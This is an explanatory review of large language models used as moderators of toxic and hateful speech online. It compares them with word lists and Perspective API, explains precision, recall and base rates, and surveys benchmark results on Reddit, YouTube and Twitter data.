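# Large language models as toxicity moderators: what they promise and how reliable they are

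## What does it mean for a language model to moderate toxic speech?

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a site's rules and acting on them. The definition in the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, covers detecting, identifying and addressing such material, "whether automated or not". Websites have automated parts of this work since the 1990s. Since 2023, researchers and platforms have also tried using large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind products such as ChatGPT. They give the model a rule and a post and ask whether the post breaks the rule.

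Moderation involves several steps besides deciding whether a post breaks a rule. First, someone has to turn a broad policy into instructions specific enough to apply, which *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) calls operationalisation, as distinct from enforcement. Then a user reports a post or software detects it, and a person or a program decides whether it breaks a rule. The platform deletes the post, hides it, suspends the author or does nothing. It may tell the author which rule the post broke, and the author may appeal and have the decision reviewed. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe uses for language models at nearly every stage, from labelling training examples to summarising evidence for human reviewers and drafting explanations for users. Most experiments on reliability test only the decision about whether a post breaks a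 rule.

### Toxicity, hate speech and implicit toxicity

Toxicity is the broadest of the terms. It covers rude, disrespectful or abusive language likely to drive people out of a discussion. This definition adapts one from Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make someone ...".

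*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with this definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but the instructions for the people who labelled Jigsaw's training data let either one suffice. Toxic posts also don't reliably drive people away. In an experiment the paper cites, removing toxic posts from social media feeds made users spend less time there.

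Hate speech is narrower than toxic speech because it covers only abuse aimed at people for belonging to a group. An insult about a stranger's driving may be toxic, but it becomes hate speech only if it attacks, say, the driver's religion or race. The United Nations, in *Understanding hate speech*, lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender among the identities that hate speech can target, and says that international human rights law has no universal definition of the term.

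Platforms therefore write their own. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads bans direct attacks on people over "protected characteristics" such as race, disability, caste and gender identity. It allows slurs when an author quotes them to condemn them or uses them self-referentially, provided the intention is clear. The wording also changes over time, so the same post can violate one version and be acceptable under the next. An earlier version banned likening women to household objects and denying that a protected group exists. The current version omits both rules and expressly permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

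A writer can convey abuse without any openly abusive word, through insinuation, sarcasm, stereotype or coded terms. This is called implicit toxicity, and it is common. In the Twitter dataset behind *THOS* (2023), about 55% of the hate speech contained no offensive language.

Researchers who build datasets for training and testing moderation tools settle these definitions differently. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, sorted tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) counts hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment together as toxicity. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, use "toxic" for vulgar or profane text, whether or not it abuses anyone. A cheerful post full of swear words is therefore toxic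 by their definition, but probably not by Perspective's published wording. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets and found that 17% didn't define their subject, 53% borrowed a definition and 30% had their own. A tool that scores badly on one of these datasets may be making mistakes, or it may be applying a different definition.

### From word lists to Perspective API

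The oldest automated tool is a list of banned words. A program searches each post for them and blocks or flags any match. Lists are cheap, and anyone can see which word set off the filter. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) explains that a narrow list of slurs can be fairly precise, but that lists miss hate that contains no slur and don't take account of context. In 1996 AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains a four-letter obscenity.

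Davidson and colleagues measured how often a long list of hate terms picks out tweets that aren't hate speech. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a public database of such terms, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 matching tweets. At least three paid workers labeled each tweet. Only 5% of the tweets were called hate speech by a majority of the workers who labeled them. Most of the rest were offensive in some other way, and some had matched because they contained words like "bird" and "charlie".

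Developers next built toxicity classifiers, smaller models trained on labelled examples solely to score text. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built an early one from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each of 115,737 comments, they collected at least ten judgements of whether it contained a personal attack. Their program broke the comments into short runs of characters, learned from the labels which runs tended to go with attacks, and scored new comments by the runs they contained. Runs of characters worked better than whole words, probably because people misspell insults. The classifier did about as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd-workers, and they could run it over all 63 million comments in their archive.

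A model of this kind relies heavily on vocabulary. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on their tweets missed one that contained no slur but declared that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States. Later classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, which turns a passage into numbers instead of writing text. Developers train it on ordinary prose and then fine-tune it on labelled comments, so it can use word order and surrounding words, but Kath and colleagues describe these classifiers as weak on sarcasm, cultural context and coded terms.

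Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, made a toxicity classifier available to anyone. A site sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1; the sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9. Other scores cover insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The site picks a threshold and might hide comments that score above it or pass them to a moderator. The service handles 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues report that at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day and its users included the New York Times.

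According to Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the models, the toxicity score reflects how similar a comment is to comments that people have called toxic. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't measure how severe the comment is or how many readers would object to it. Hartmann and colleagues list other weaknesses. The service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, without the conversation around it. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because of the identity it names. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers, and when researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

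Jigsaw will run the service until 31 December 2026 and then close it, without directly helping customers move, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and shrinking demand for a standalone tool. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread among users of the forum software Discourse, one user responded by asking about replacing the service with general language models.

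### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Nobody has to label anything as toxic for this, but the text includes insults, quarrels, moderators' notices and arguments about whether a joke was racist, so the model's predictions come to reflect how such exchanges usually go. A model fresh from pretraining is still an awkward moderator, because its most probable continuation of a question may be another question rather than an answer.

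In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on written tasks paired with correct answers, so that it learns to follow instructions. The objective is still to predict the next token, though usually only the tokens of the answer count. Edman and colleagues converted 36 English datasets into this form. Each item contains a text, a question about whether it belongs to a category such as "hateful", and the correct answer, "yes" or "no". General-purpose models are trained on a far wider mix of tasks, including writing summaries, translations and computer code.

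Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences, whereas instruction tuning uses example answers. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted reward, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Raters tend to favour helpful, polite and harmless replies. They rate the model's own replies rather than whether other people's posts break a forum's rules, but the training can still affect how the model moderates. Kath and colleagues cite research in which instruction-tuned models labelled too few posts abusive and models with RLHF labelled too many.

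A prompted model has not been trained specifically for moderation, so the prompt has to include anything particular to the platform. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the prompt q as an instruction, a policy and a piece of content joined together. The model then gives P(y | q), the probability of each label y given that prompt. With two labels, y is either "violation" or "no violation".

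In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, to judge comments from 95 Reddit communities. Each prompt told the model to act as a moderation assistant for the community and gave it the community's description, its numbered rules and a comment. It asked for a yes or no on removal, the text and number of any rule broken, a rating from 1 to 5 for how serious the violation was, and an explanation. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning that it contained no labelled examples, whereas a few-shot prompt would include a handful. Moderation-tuned models such as Meta's Llama Guard, which are further trained on moderation decisions, also take a policy in the prompt.

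The model answers by generating one token after another, and a developer can get a score from it in two ways. The developer can ask for a score, as Kumar and colleagues did with their 1-to-5 rating, and the model generates it as text. The developer can also calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.6 as the next token and "no" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. Ignoring those other tokens, the score for a violation is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

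A model's stated reasons can affect its label only if the model generates them first. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* tells the model to work through the policies step by step before giving its assessment. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asks for a reason only after the model has decided, in the form of a two- or three-sentence explanation with word-for-word quotations from the policy. Such an explanation may still help an author who wants to appeal, but it may not describe how the model reached its decision.

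### Measuring the verdicts

Researchers test a moderator by comparing its decisions with human labels. For example, people might label 100 of 1,000 comments as violations.

| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Model leaves it | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly violations, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. When it is low, many of the flagged posts are innocent. Recall is the share of true violations that the model flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. When it is low, much of the abuse stays up. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower figure, so a model can't get a good F1 by flagging everything. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1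 for the "no violation" class is 0.97, so macro F1 is 0.82. The model also flags 80 posts where people flagged 100, which is called under-prediction; flagging more would be over-prediction.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94% in this example. This makes the model look better than it is, because a model that never flagged anything would score 90%. Averages over classes can mislead in the same way. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an overall precision of 0.91, but only 0.44 on hate speech.

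Precision also depends on how common violations are. Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in only about 1% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. If the model in the table kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on a forum where violations were that rare, roughly 21% of the comments it flagged would be real violations. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, which makes communities easier to compare but gives little indication of how many false alarms a moderator would face in practice.

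A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the posts it calls violations with 80% confidence are violations. A platform needs calibration if it wants to delete clear cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a person. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's scores are not calibrated in this way because Jigsaw scaled them to a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real forum.

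All of these figures treat human judgements as "ground truth". Wulczyn and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some disagreement comes from error. Davidson and colleagues suspect that hurried workers marked a tweet as hateful because it called curiosity a bitch. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), a second round of annotation changed 201 labels in a test set of German newspaper comments. But people also differ in what they find toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment, LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to flag a random comment.

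Moderators' past decisions are no more reliable as a standard. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric compared GPT-3.5's decisions with Reddit removals from 2016 and 2017 but collected the communities' rules years later, so some removals may have been based on rules that had since changed.

Most datasets keep a single label per post, which hides the disagreement among annotators. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that used a simple majority vote and nine that threw out posts on which annotators differed, which removes the hard cases. Wulczyn and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the share of annotators who called a comment an attack, so a comment that seven out of ten people called an attack was labeled 0.7 rather than 1. These classifiers were slightly better than ones trained on majority-vote labels, even at predicting the majority's verdict.

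## Why try a general-purpose model in place of a toxicity classifier?

A toxicity classifier learns a platform's rules only from posts that people have labelled. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a model for applying written policies, points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It can only approximate the policy from what the flagged posts have in common. A prompted model receives the policy itself along with each post, which is the main argument for using one.

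Dave Willner has argued at length for moderating with general-purpose models. He was on Facebook's original team of moderators, wrote some of its earliest content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI. In a talk published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, he argued that moderation fails more because people are bad at sorting posts than because platforms have bad values. He recalled asking twelve Facebook employees, who had handled child sexual abuse material for a year, to decide without conferring which items to report. They agreed about 40% of the time. A classifier trained on labels like these reproduces the inconsistency. Willner also has a commercial interest in moderation with general-purpose models. He and Samidh Chakrabarti, formerly of Meta, have founded a company that provides it to platforms, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content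 Moderation*.

### Changing the rule without new labels

Suppose a forum decides that insults about someone's caste now count as hate speech. If it uses a classifier, moderators have to learn the new rule and label examples under it, and then engineers retrain the model. Willner said this takes thousands or tens of thousands of examples, and that as a result platforms' classifiers typically don't match their current policies. Updating a prompted model only requires someone to add "caste" to the list of protected traits in the prompt.

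*Policy-as-Prompt*, by researchers at Spotify, gives this approach its name and notes that it loses an advantage of training a classifier on thousands of labels, where individual mistakes partly average out. Without that averaging, the prompt's wording has to express every distinction the platform cares about.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) set out a procedure for getting that wording right:

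1. Policy experts write a guideline, choose a small number of examples and label them according to it. OpenAI calls these examples the golden set.
2. GPT-4 gets the guideline and the examples, without the experts' labels, and produces its own.
3. The experts look at the disagreements. They can ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind a label, which may expose an ambiguous definition.
4. They clarify the guideline and run the model again, repeating this until they are satisfied.
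5. If the platform has a lot of content to check, it can use GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller model.

Search Engine Journal describes an OpenAI example in which a person labelled a post K3, for promoting non-violent harm, while GPT-4 found no violation of the policy on illicit behaviour. The model's stated reason helped the reviewer see where the policy was unclear.

The wording of a rule can affect whether a comment is removed. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) gives "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" as an example of a vague rule. Suppose it is applied to an invented comment, "People from that temple shouldn't be allowed to rent on our street." The comment contains no slur, and the rule neither defines "offensive" nor lists the groups. One reader could remove the comment for trying to exclude people over their religion, while another could leave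 it up as a rude opinion about housing. A model could also read the rule either way, and its verdict would depend on associations from its training.

The sample policy in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) is more precise. It lists religion as a protected characteristic, and its most severe category covers "planning, organizing, or threatening expulsion, segregation, exclusion, or discrimination" against a protected group. Suppose a platform bans only that category. Read literally, the rule permits the comment, because the commenter wants people excluded but isn't planning, organising or threatening anything. If the experts had labelled it a violation, their disagreement with the model would reveal the gap in the rule. They could add "or calling for" and run the model again. The comment would then break the rule, while the same remark about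 golfers would stay up because the policy lists hobbies as unprotected.

Policies written this way get long. Willner and Chakrabarti recommend defining each term once, splitting broad categories into small ones, and listing what a category excludes before what it includes. They concede that the resulting policy can be a burden to maintain and so repetitive that people find it hard to read. This is a real drawback if users are supposed to follow the same rules.

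OpenAI said its procedure cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours, but gave no breakdown of either figure. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object that editing a sentence is quick but drafting, evaluating and trialling the new prompt is not. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 did worse than experienced moderators and better than lightly trained ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. A fair comparison would time both methods from the decision to change a rule until each reached the same error rate. It would also need to test them on new posts, because experts who keep editing a prompt until a model's labels match theirs on a small golden set may end up with wording that works only on that set.

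Chakrabarti and colleagues later automated much of the search for unclear wording. They had a language model paraphrase a policy, then used a tool built on GPT-4 to label a collection of posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts whose labels differed, revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This saves a lot of labelling, but a post mislabelled the same way under both versions never reaches a reviewer.

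### When a small edit changes too much

OpenAI counted sensitivity to "granular differences in wording" among GPT-4's advantages. This sensitivity helps when an edit to a policy is meant to change the rule, but the Spotify researchers tested edits that were not meant to change it. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 2,115 playlist requests and several versions of the same policy. The model was about 79% accurate with both a version that had altered punctuation and a more concise version, but its verdicts on some requests differed between the two. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed these differences.

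Quick policy changes are an established advantage only if an edit changes the verdicts it is meant to change and no others. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* lists the effect of policy changes as an open question, but it shows that current models respond to added detail. The researchers gave models including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 short definitions of the labels used by the social network Bluesky, then added detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes. The added rules roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%.

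Past decisions could partly replace written rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system in which a program finds stored cases similar enough to a new post and counts their labels as votes. A platform changes its policy by relabelling the stored cases, which brings back some of the labelling that a prompt avoids. In the Bluesky experiment, prompts containing past decisions did about as well as written rules with the best models, but cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

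Applying written rules with a large model is expensive. Labelling the experiment's 4,000 posts with GPT-5.6 cost between $17 and $63, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included. At the lowest rate, handling Perspective's peak load of 500 million requests a day would cost about $2 million a day, although short comments without images would be cheaper. OpenAI runs small classifiers first to select content for its policy-reading model. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

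The optional fifth step in the GPT-4 procedure reduces expense by training a small model on GPT-4's labels. This gives up part of the benefit, because the small model is a classifier again and someone has to retrain it if the policy changes. The delay is shorter than before, since GPT-4 can supply the new labels quickly. Chakrabarti and colleagues instead built a small model that takes the policy as an input.

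### One model for many sets of rules

If the rule is in the prompt, a platform can use the same model for a support group that bans swearing and a comedy forum that allows it. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in much this way for 95 Reddit communities. Franco, Gaggi and Palazzi (2024), in *Integrating Content Moderation Systems with Large Language Models*, want to extend the idea to individuals, so that someone with a traumatic past could filter out material that other users are happy to see. That is hard to do with a classifier trained on the platform's policy.

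Willner expects larger effects. He argued that moderation is so laborious that it pushes social media towards a few big companies with a single global standard. Cheaper enforcement could make regional rules practical and help decentralised networks such as Mastodon grow. A prompt can also hold more policy than a person can. He said the limit for human moderators is about five or six pages, whereas *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that Meta's policy has more than 26,000 words.

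Fitting a policy into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will apply all of it. OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right under every one. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports scores of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and 43.2% for GPT-5, a general model that OpenAI has since replaced. This scoring is harsh, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 47%. But a platform that wants to know exactly which rule a post broke needs verdicts that are right under every policy.

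A more direct test is to have a model judge the same posts under contradictory rules. If the model flags a post under a strict rule but passes it under a permissive one, it is following the written rules. If it flags the post both times, its training is probably overriding the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues built test data of this kind, but only in English and only for rules clear enough to yield consistent labels. The data doesn't cover harder rules, such as those that depend on an author's intention.

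Neumann and colleagues doubt that a prompt would give communities the promised control. A forum's rules would rank below the model developer's own instructions, which the community doesn't control. Volunteers who stop judging cases may also lose the knowledge they need to revise the rules, and may start writing rules to suit the model. These objections would apply even if the model made few mistakes. To answer them, a platform would have to show that members can still see the instructions, contest decisions and get the rules changed.

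### Context, reasons and languages

A prompt can include what Perspective leaves out, such as the parent comment, the whole thread and a description of the community, so a model could treat "you're dead" differently in a chess forum and in a quarrel between former partners. But Willner acknowledged that if one person calls another an elephant, it could mean old, fat, wise or Republican, and only the two of them may know which. Reclaimed slurs pose the same difficulty for platforms because the verdict depends on who is speaking and to whom. Supporters therefore need to show that adding the thread corrects verdicts that depend on it and leaves the others unchanged. The Bluesky experiment didn't test this because it presented every post without its thread.

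A classifier's score of 0.9 doesn't give someone whose comment was deleted a reason they can contest. Human moderators often can't give one either, since someone who makes a thousand decisions a day won't remember yesterday's. A language model can write a reason for every decision. Willner called these "reason-shaped answers" and argued that they're useful for fixing a policy whether or not the model is really reasoning. This is easy to test by checking whether edits based on the model's reasons correct more errors on new posts than edits made without them. Explaining a decision to the person it affects is harder, because a plausible explanation can be misleading. Bernard reports research by Matthew Katsaros of Yale and collaborators in which people thought less of language models than of humans as moderators, but the models did build trust when they explained decisions and helped users understand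 the policy.

A classifier needs labelled examples in each language, while a general-purpose model has already trained on text in many languages and might apply a policy written in English to a Swahili post. Showing that this works would require error rates for each language, measured against the judgements of people who speak it. In 2025 Willner himself still listed performance across languages and cultures among the unanswered questions.

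### Sparing people from the material

Willner considers it morally urgent to take people off front-line moderation. The work is traumatic, badly paid and often dull, and he said that outsourced safety staff at Airbnb, where he also worked, stayed about nine months on average. He compared better breaks and counselling to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the job. Calls for moderators with more cultural knowledge also trouble him, because they amount to recruiting the people targeted by abuse to read it. He accepted that outsourcing firms would cut jobs, but didn't think losing a dangerous job was necessarily bad, and he expected new jobs to appear in overseeing the systems.

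The welfare argument is stronger against human review than against classifiers, which already spare people from viewing much of the material. A prompted model also reduces the labelling needed to train a classifier, and perhaps the number of doubtful posts that people have to check. OpenAI's procedure still needs experts to label the golden set, and the company wants human effort to go to complex edge cases. If the model handles the dull posts and leaves the most disturbing ones, each reviewer on a smaller team could see more disturbing material than before. A platform claiming a welfare benefit should therefore report how many hours its remaining reviewers spend on disturbing material and how their mental health changes, as well as how many posts the model handled.

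## How accurately do prompted models find toxic text?

*Watch Your Language*, an early benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, GPT-3.5 applied the rules of 95 Reddit communities. In the other, several models rated the toxicity of 10,000 comments, and the researchers compared the ratings with Perspective's scores.

### Applying the rules of 95 communities

For each community, the researchers drew 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up, and asked GPT-3.5 whether it would remove each one. In the median community, its answers matched the moderators' decisions on 63.7% of comments. Median precision was 83%, so moderators had usually removed the comments that GPT-3.5 flagged. But median recall was only 39.8%, meaning it missed about three in five of the comments they had removed. Some of these misses may have occurred because the rules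 in the prompt were newer than the removals. These figures are for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the March version gave noticeably different ones.

GPT-3.5's accuracy varied widely between communities. On r/movies, accuracy was 81.5%, with 95% precision and 68% recall. On r/askscience, accuracy was 38.5%, worse than a coin toss, with 87% precision and 11% recall. That accuracy figure is odd, because the same precision and recall would give about 55% on an even split of removed and kept comments. The three numbers are consistent only if roughly two-thirds of the sample were removed comments. The 11% recall is the clearer sign of failure. Kumar and colleagues point out that r/askscience is for discussion with experts, and that moderating it takes a lot of outside knowledge. A moderator there may delete a polite comment because its science is wrong.

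The researchers tried adding Reddit's site-wide etiquette to the prompt and, separately, telling the model to think step by step, but neither changed overall performance much on three communities. Google's Gemini Pro did about as well as GPT-3.5 on the same three. Crossmod, a tool trained on the same collection of removals, had reached 86% accuracy, so the past decisions evidently contained information that the written rules didn't. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) similarly reports that prompted models were only moderately accurate on Reddit and had trouble with rules particular to a community, as opposed to near-universal bans on incivility and hate speech.

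### When violations are rare

Violations are far rarer on most forums than in this evenly split experiment, but the median recall and precision can be used to estimate how the model would perform there. At 39.8% recall, the model correctly flags 199 of 500 removed comments. If those are 83% of all its flags, it also wrongly flags about 41 of the 500 acceptable comments, or roughly 8%.

If a forum receives 10,000 comments and 100 of them (1%) break its rules, the model would catch about 40. It would also flag 8% of the 9,900 acceptable comments, or around 800, so only about 5% of the comments it flagged would break the rules. This example is only illustrative, because the median precision and median recall may come from different communities.

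Kumar and colleagues also ran a live test in late 2023. They collected new comments from 62 of the communities and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Precision fell to 6.2%, and average recall from 43% to 29%. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but because moderators removed only 2% of comments on average, a model that flagged nothing would have scored about 98%.

The real precision was probably higher than 6.2%, because moderators miss a lot. Two people reviewed GPT-3.5's mistakes on the older r/worldnews comments and agreed with the model in 48% of the cases where it had flagged a comment that moderators kept. One of these comments called another user an idiot, with an expletive. If the same share applied to the live test, about half of the flags would have been justified. The model would then be useful for pointing moderators to comments they had overlooked, but a platform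 that automatically deleted every flagged comment would still be wrong about half the time.

Many errors came from missing context. The researchers took 4,131 live errors on comments that replied to someone, added the parent comment to the prompt, and ran the model again. This corrected 40% of the false alarms but only 6% of the missed violations, or 35% of the errors overall. They reran only the errors, so the result doesn't show how many correct verdicts the extra context would have overturned.

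### The comparison with Perspective

For the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Five people had rated each comment in an earlier study, and it counted as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". The researchers included Perspective's definition of toxicity in the prompt and asked for a rating from 1 to 10.

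GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both reached an F1 of 0.75, Gemini Pro 0.74 and GPT-3 0.72. Perspective reached 0.64 when the researchers flagged everything with a toxicity score above 0.5, and less at higher thresholds. Llama 2, which a moderator could run without paying a provider, did badly because only 32% of its replies were in a format the researchers could read. Its F1 on those replies was 0.68.

The gap between 0.75 and 0.64 overstates the language models' lead. When half of the comments are toxic, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.67, so Perspective would have scored at least that with a low enough threshold. The researchers tried nearly every cut-off on the language models' 10-point scale, but only 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for Perspective's toxicity score. The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen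 toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Perspective's was 0.76, and those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro ranged from 0.77 to 0.81.

GPT-4 and Perspective differed more at strict thresholds. Flagging only the comments that GPT-4 rated 10 gave 94% precision and 25% recall. Perspective at a threshold of 0.9 had similar precision, 92%, but found only 5% of the toxic comments. A site that wanted to delete only the clearest cases would have caught about five times as many toxic comments with GPT-4.

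On a sample of 1,000 comments, removing the definition of toxicity from the prompt cut GPT-3.5's recall from 0.84 to 0.13. Without the definition, the model applied a much narrower idea of toxicity than the people who labelled the comments.

A year later, *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 with two specialised systems, OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3. The general models were more accurate overall, with fewer false positives and fewer false negatives.

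In *Watch Your Language*, though, bigger models did only slightly better. GPT-4 scored only 0.03 higher than GPT-3, and Kumar and colleagues suggested a "potential performance plateau" for language models on toxicity detection.

### Newer models on real posts

Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on 5,080 YouTube comments, some in Arabic or Indonesian. The comments came from four videos where more than 20% of an initial sample was abusive. The prompt asked for a 1 if a comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language" and a 0 otherwise, without defining these terms. F1 was 0.86 for GPT-4.1, 0.82 for Gemini and 0.81 for Claude. Gemini missed fewer of the 1,334 harmful comments than Claude (167 versus 373) but flagged more harmless ones (354 versus 83). Newer versions have replaced all three models.

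*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted models on 766 posts from Reddit communities about AI. Half came from general communities and half from ones devoted to supporting, opposing or debating the technology. Three researchers labelled the posts using Perspective's definition of toxicity and found 14.6% of them toxic. The prompts contained the definition and rules for borderline cases, such as a rule that criticism of an AI company isn't toxic unless it becomes rude or insulting. GPT-5.4-mini did best, with an F1 of 0.76. Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.73, Kimi-K2 and the older GPT-4o-mini 0.70, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.62, and GLM-4-32B 0.50. GPT-5-mini found 98% of the toxic posts, but half of the posts it flagged weren't toxic, so its F1 was 0.67.

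The last column repeats the GPT-3.5 base-rate calculation for these results. It shows what share of flags would be correct if 1% of posts were violations and the error rates stayed the same.

| Test | Model | Recall | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit rules (medians) | GPT-3.5 | 40% | 8% | 83% | 5% |
| YouTube comments | GPT-4.1 | 84% | 4% | 89% | 18% |
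| YouTube comments | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 9% | 77% | 9% |
| YouTube comments | Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 2% | 92% | 25% |
| Reddit posts about AI | GPT-5-mini | 98% | 17% | 50% | 6% |
| Reddit posts about AI | GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 5% | 73% | 14% |

Most of these models would do better than GPT-3.5, but at least three-quarters of their flags would still be wrong. These estimates may be too pessimistic, since an ordinary comment is probably easier to correctly identify as acceptable than a heated but acceptable one under a video full of abuse.

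Combining models could reduce false flags. Muminovic's three models unanimously flagged only 12 of the 3,746 harmless YouTube comments. If 1% of comments were harmful, as many as 69% of the unanimous flags could be right. However, a platform that acted only on unanimous flags would have to pay for three models, and it could catch no more than 72% of harmful comments, the share that Claude found.

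### A full day of Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rarity directly, using 540,000 tweets in eight languages sampled from one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Zero-shot GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision. Perspective and the open-source classifiers did no better as automatic moderators, because no threshold gave both high precision and high recall.

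The classifiers' main false alarms were tweets that were profane or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. These made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it. A dataset with plenty of hate speech and few merely offensive posts would hide this problem.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding whether each one was hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If moderators read only those, roughly one tweet in 22 would be hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. GPT-5.1 gave a single label per tweet in this test, so it couldn't be used for ranking, but a developer could have it produce scores instead.

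### Different datasets, different winners

More recent OpenAI models haven't solved the problem either. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna the definition of hate speech that went with each of four English datasets. Two of the datasets contain posts from real platforms:

- On 3,203 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, Sol had a macro F1 of 0.68 and Luna 0.69.
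- On 1,924 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, Sol scored 0.78 and Luna 0.68. Luna found 94% of the hateful posts in this set, but only 49% of its flags were right.

The models again had trouble separating hate speech from other offensive language. When Paschalides and colleagues had them label the Twitter and Gab posts as "hate", "offensive" or "normal", Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate.

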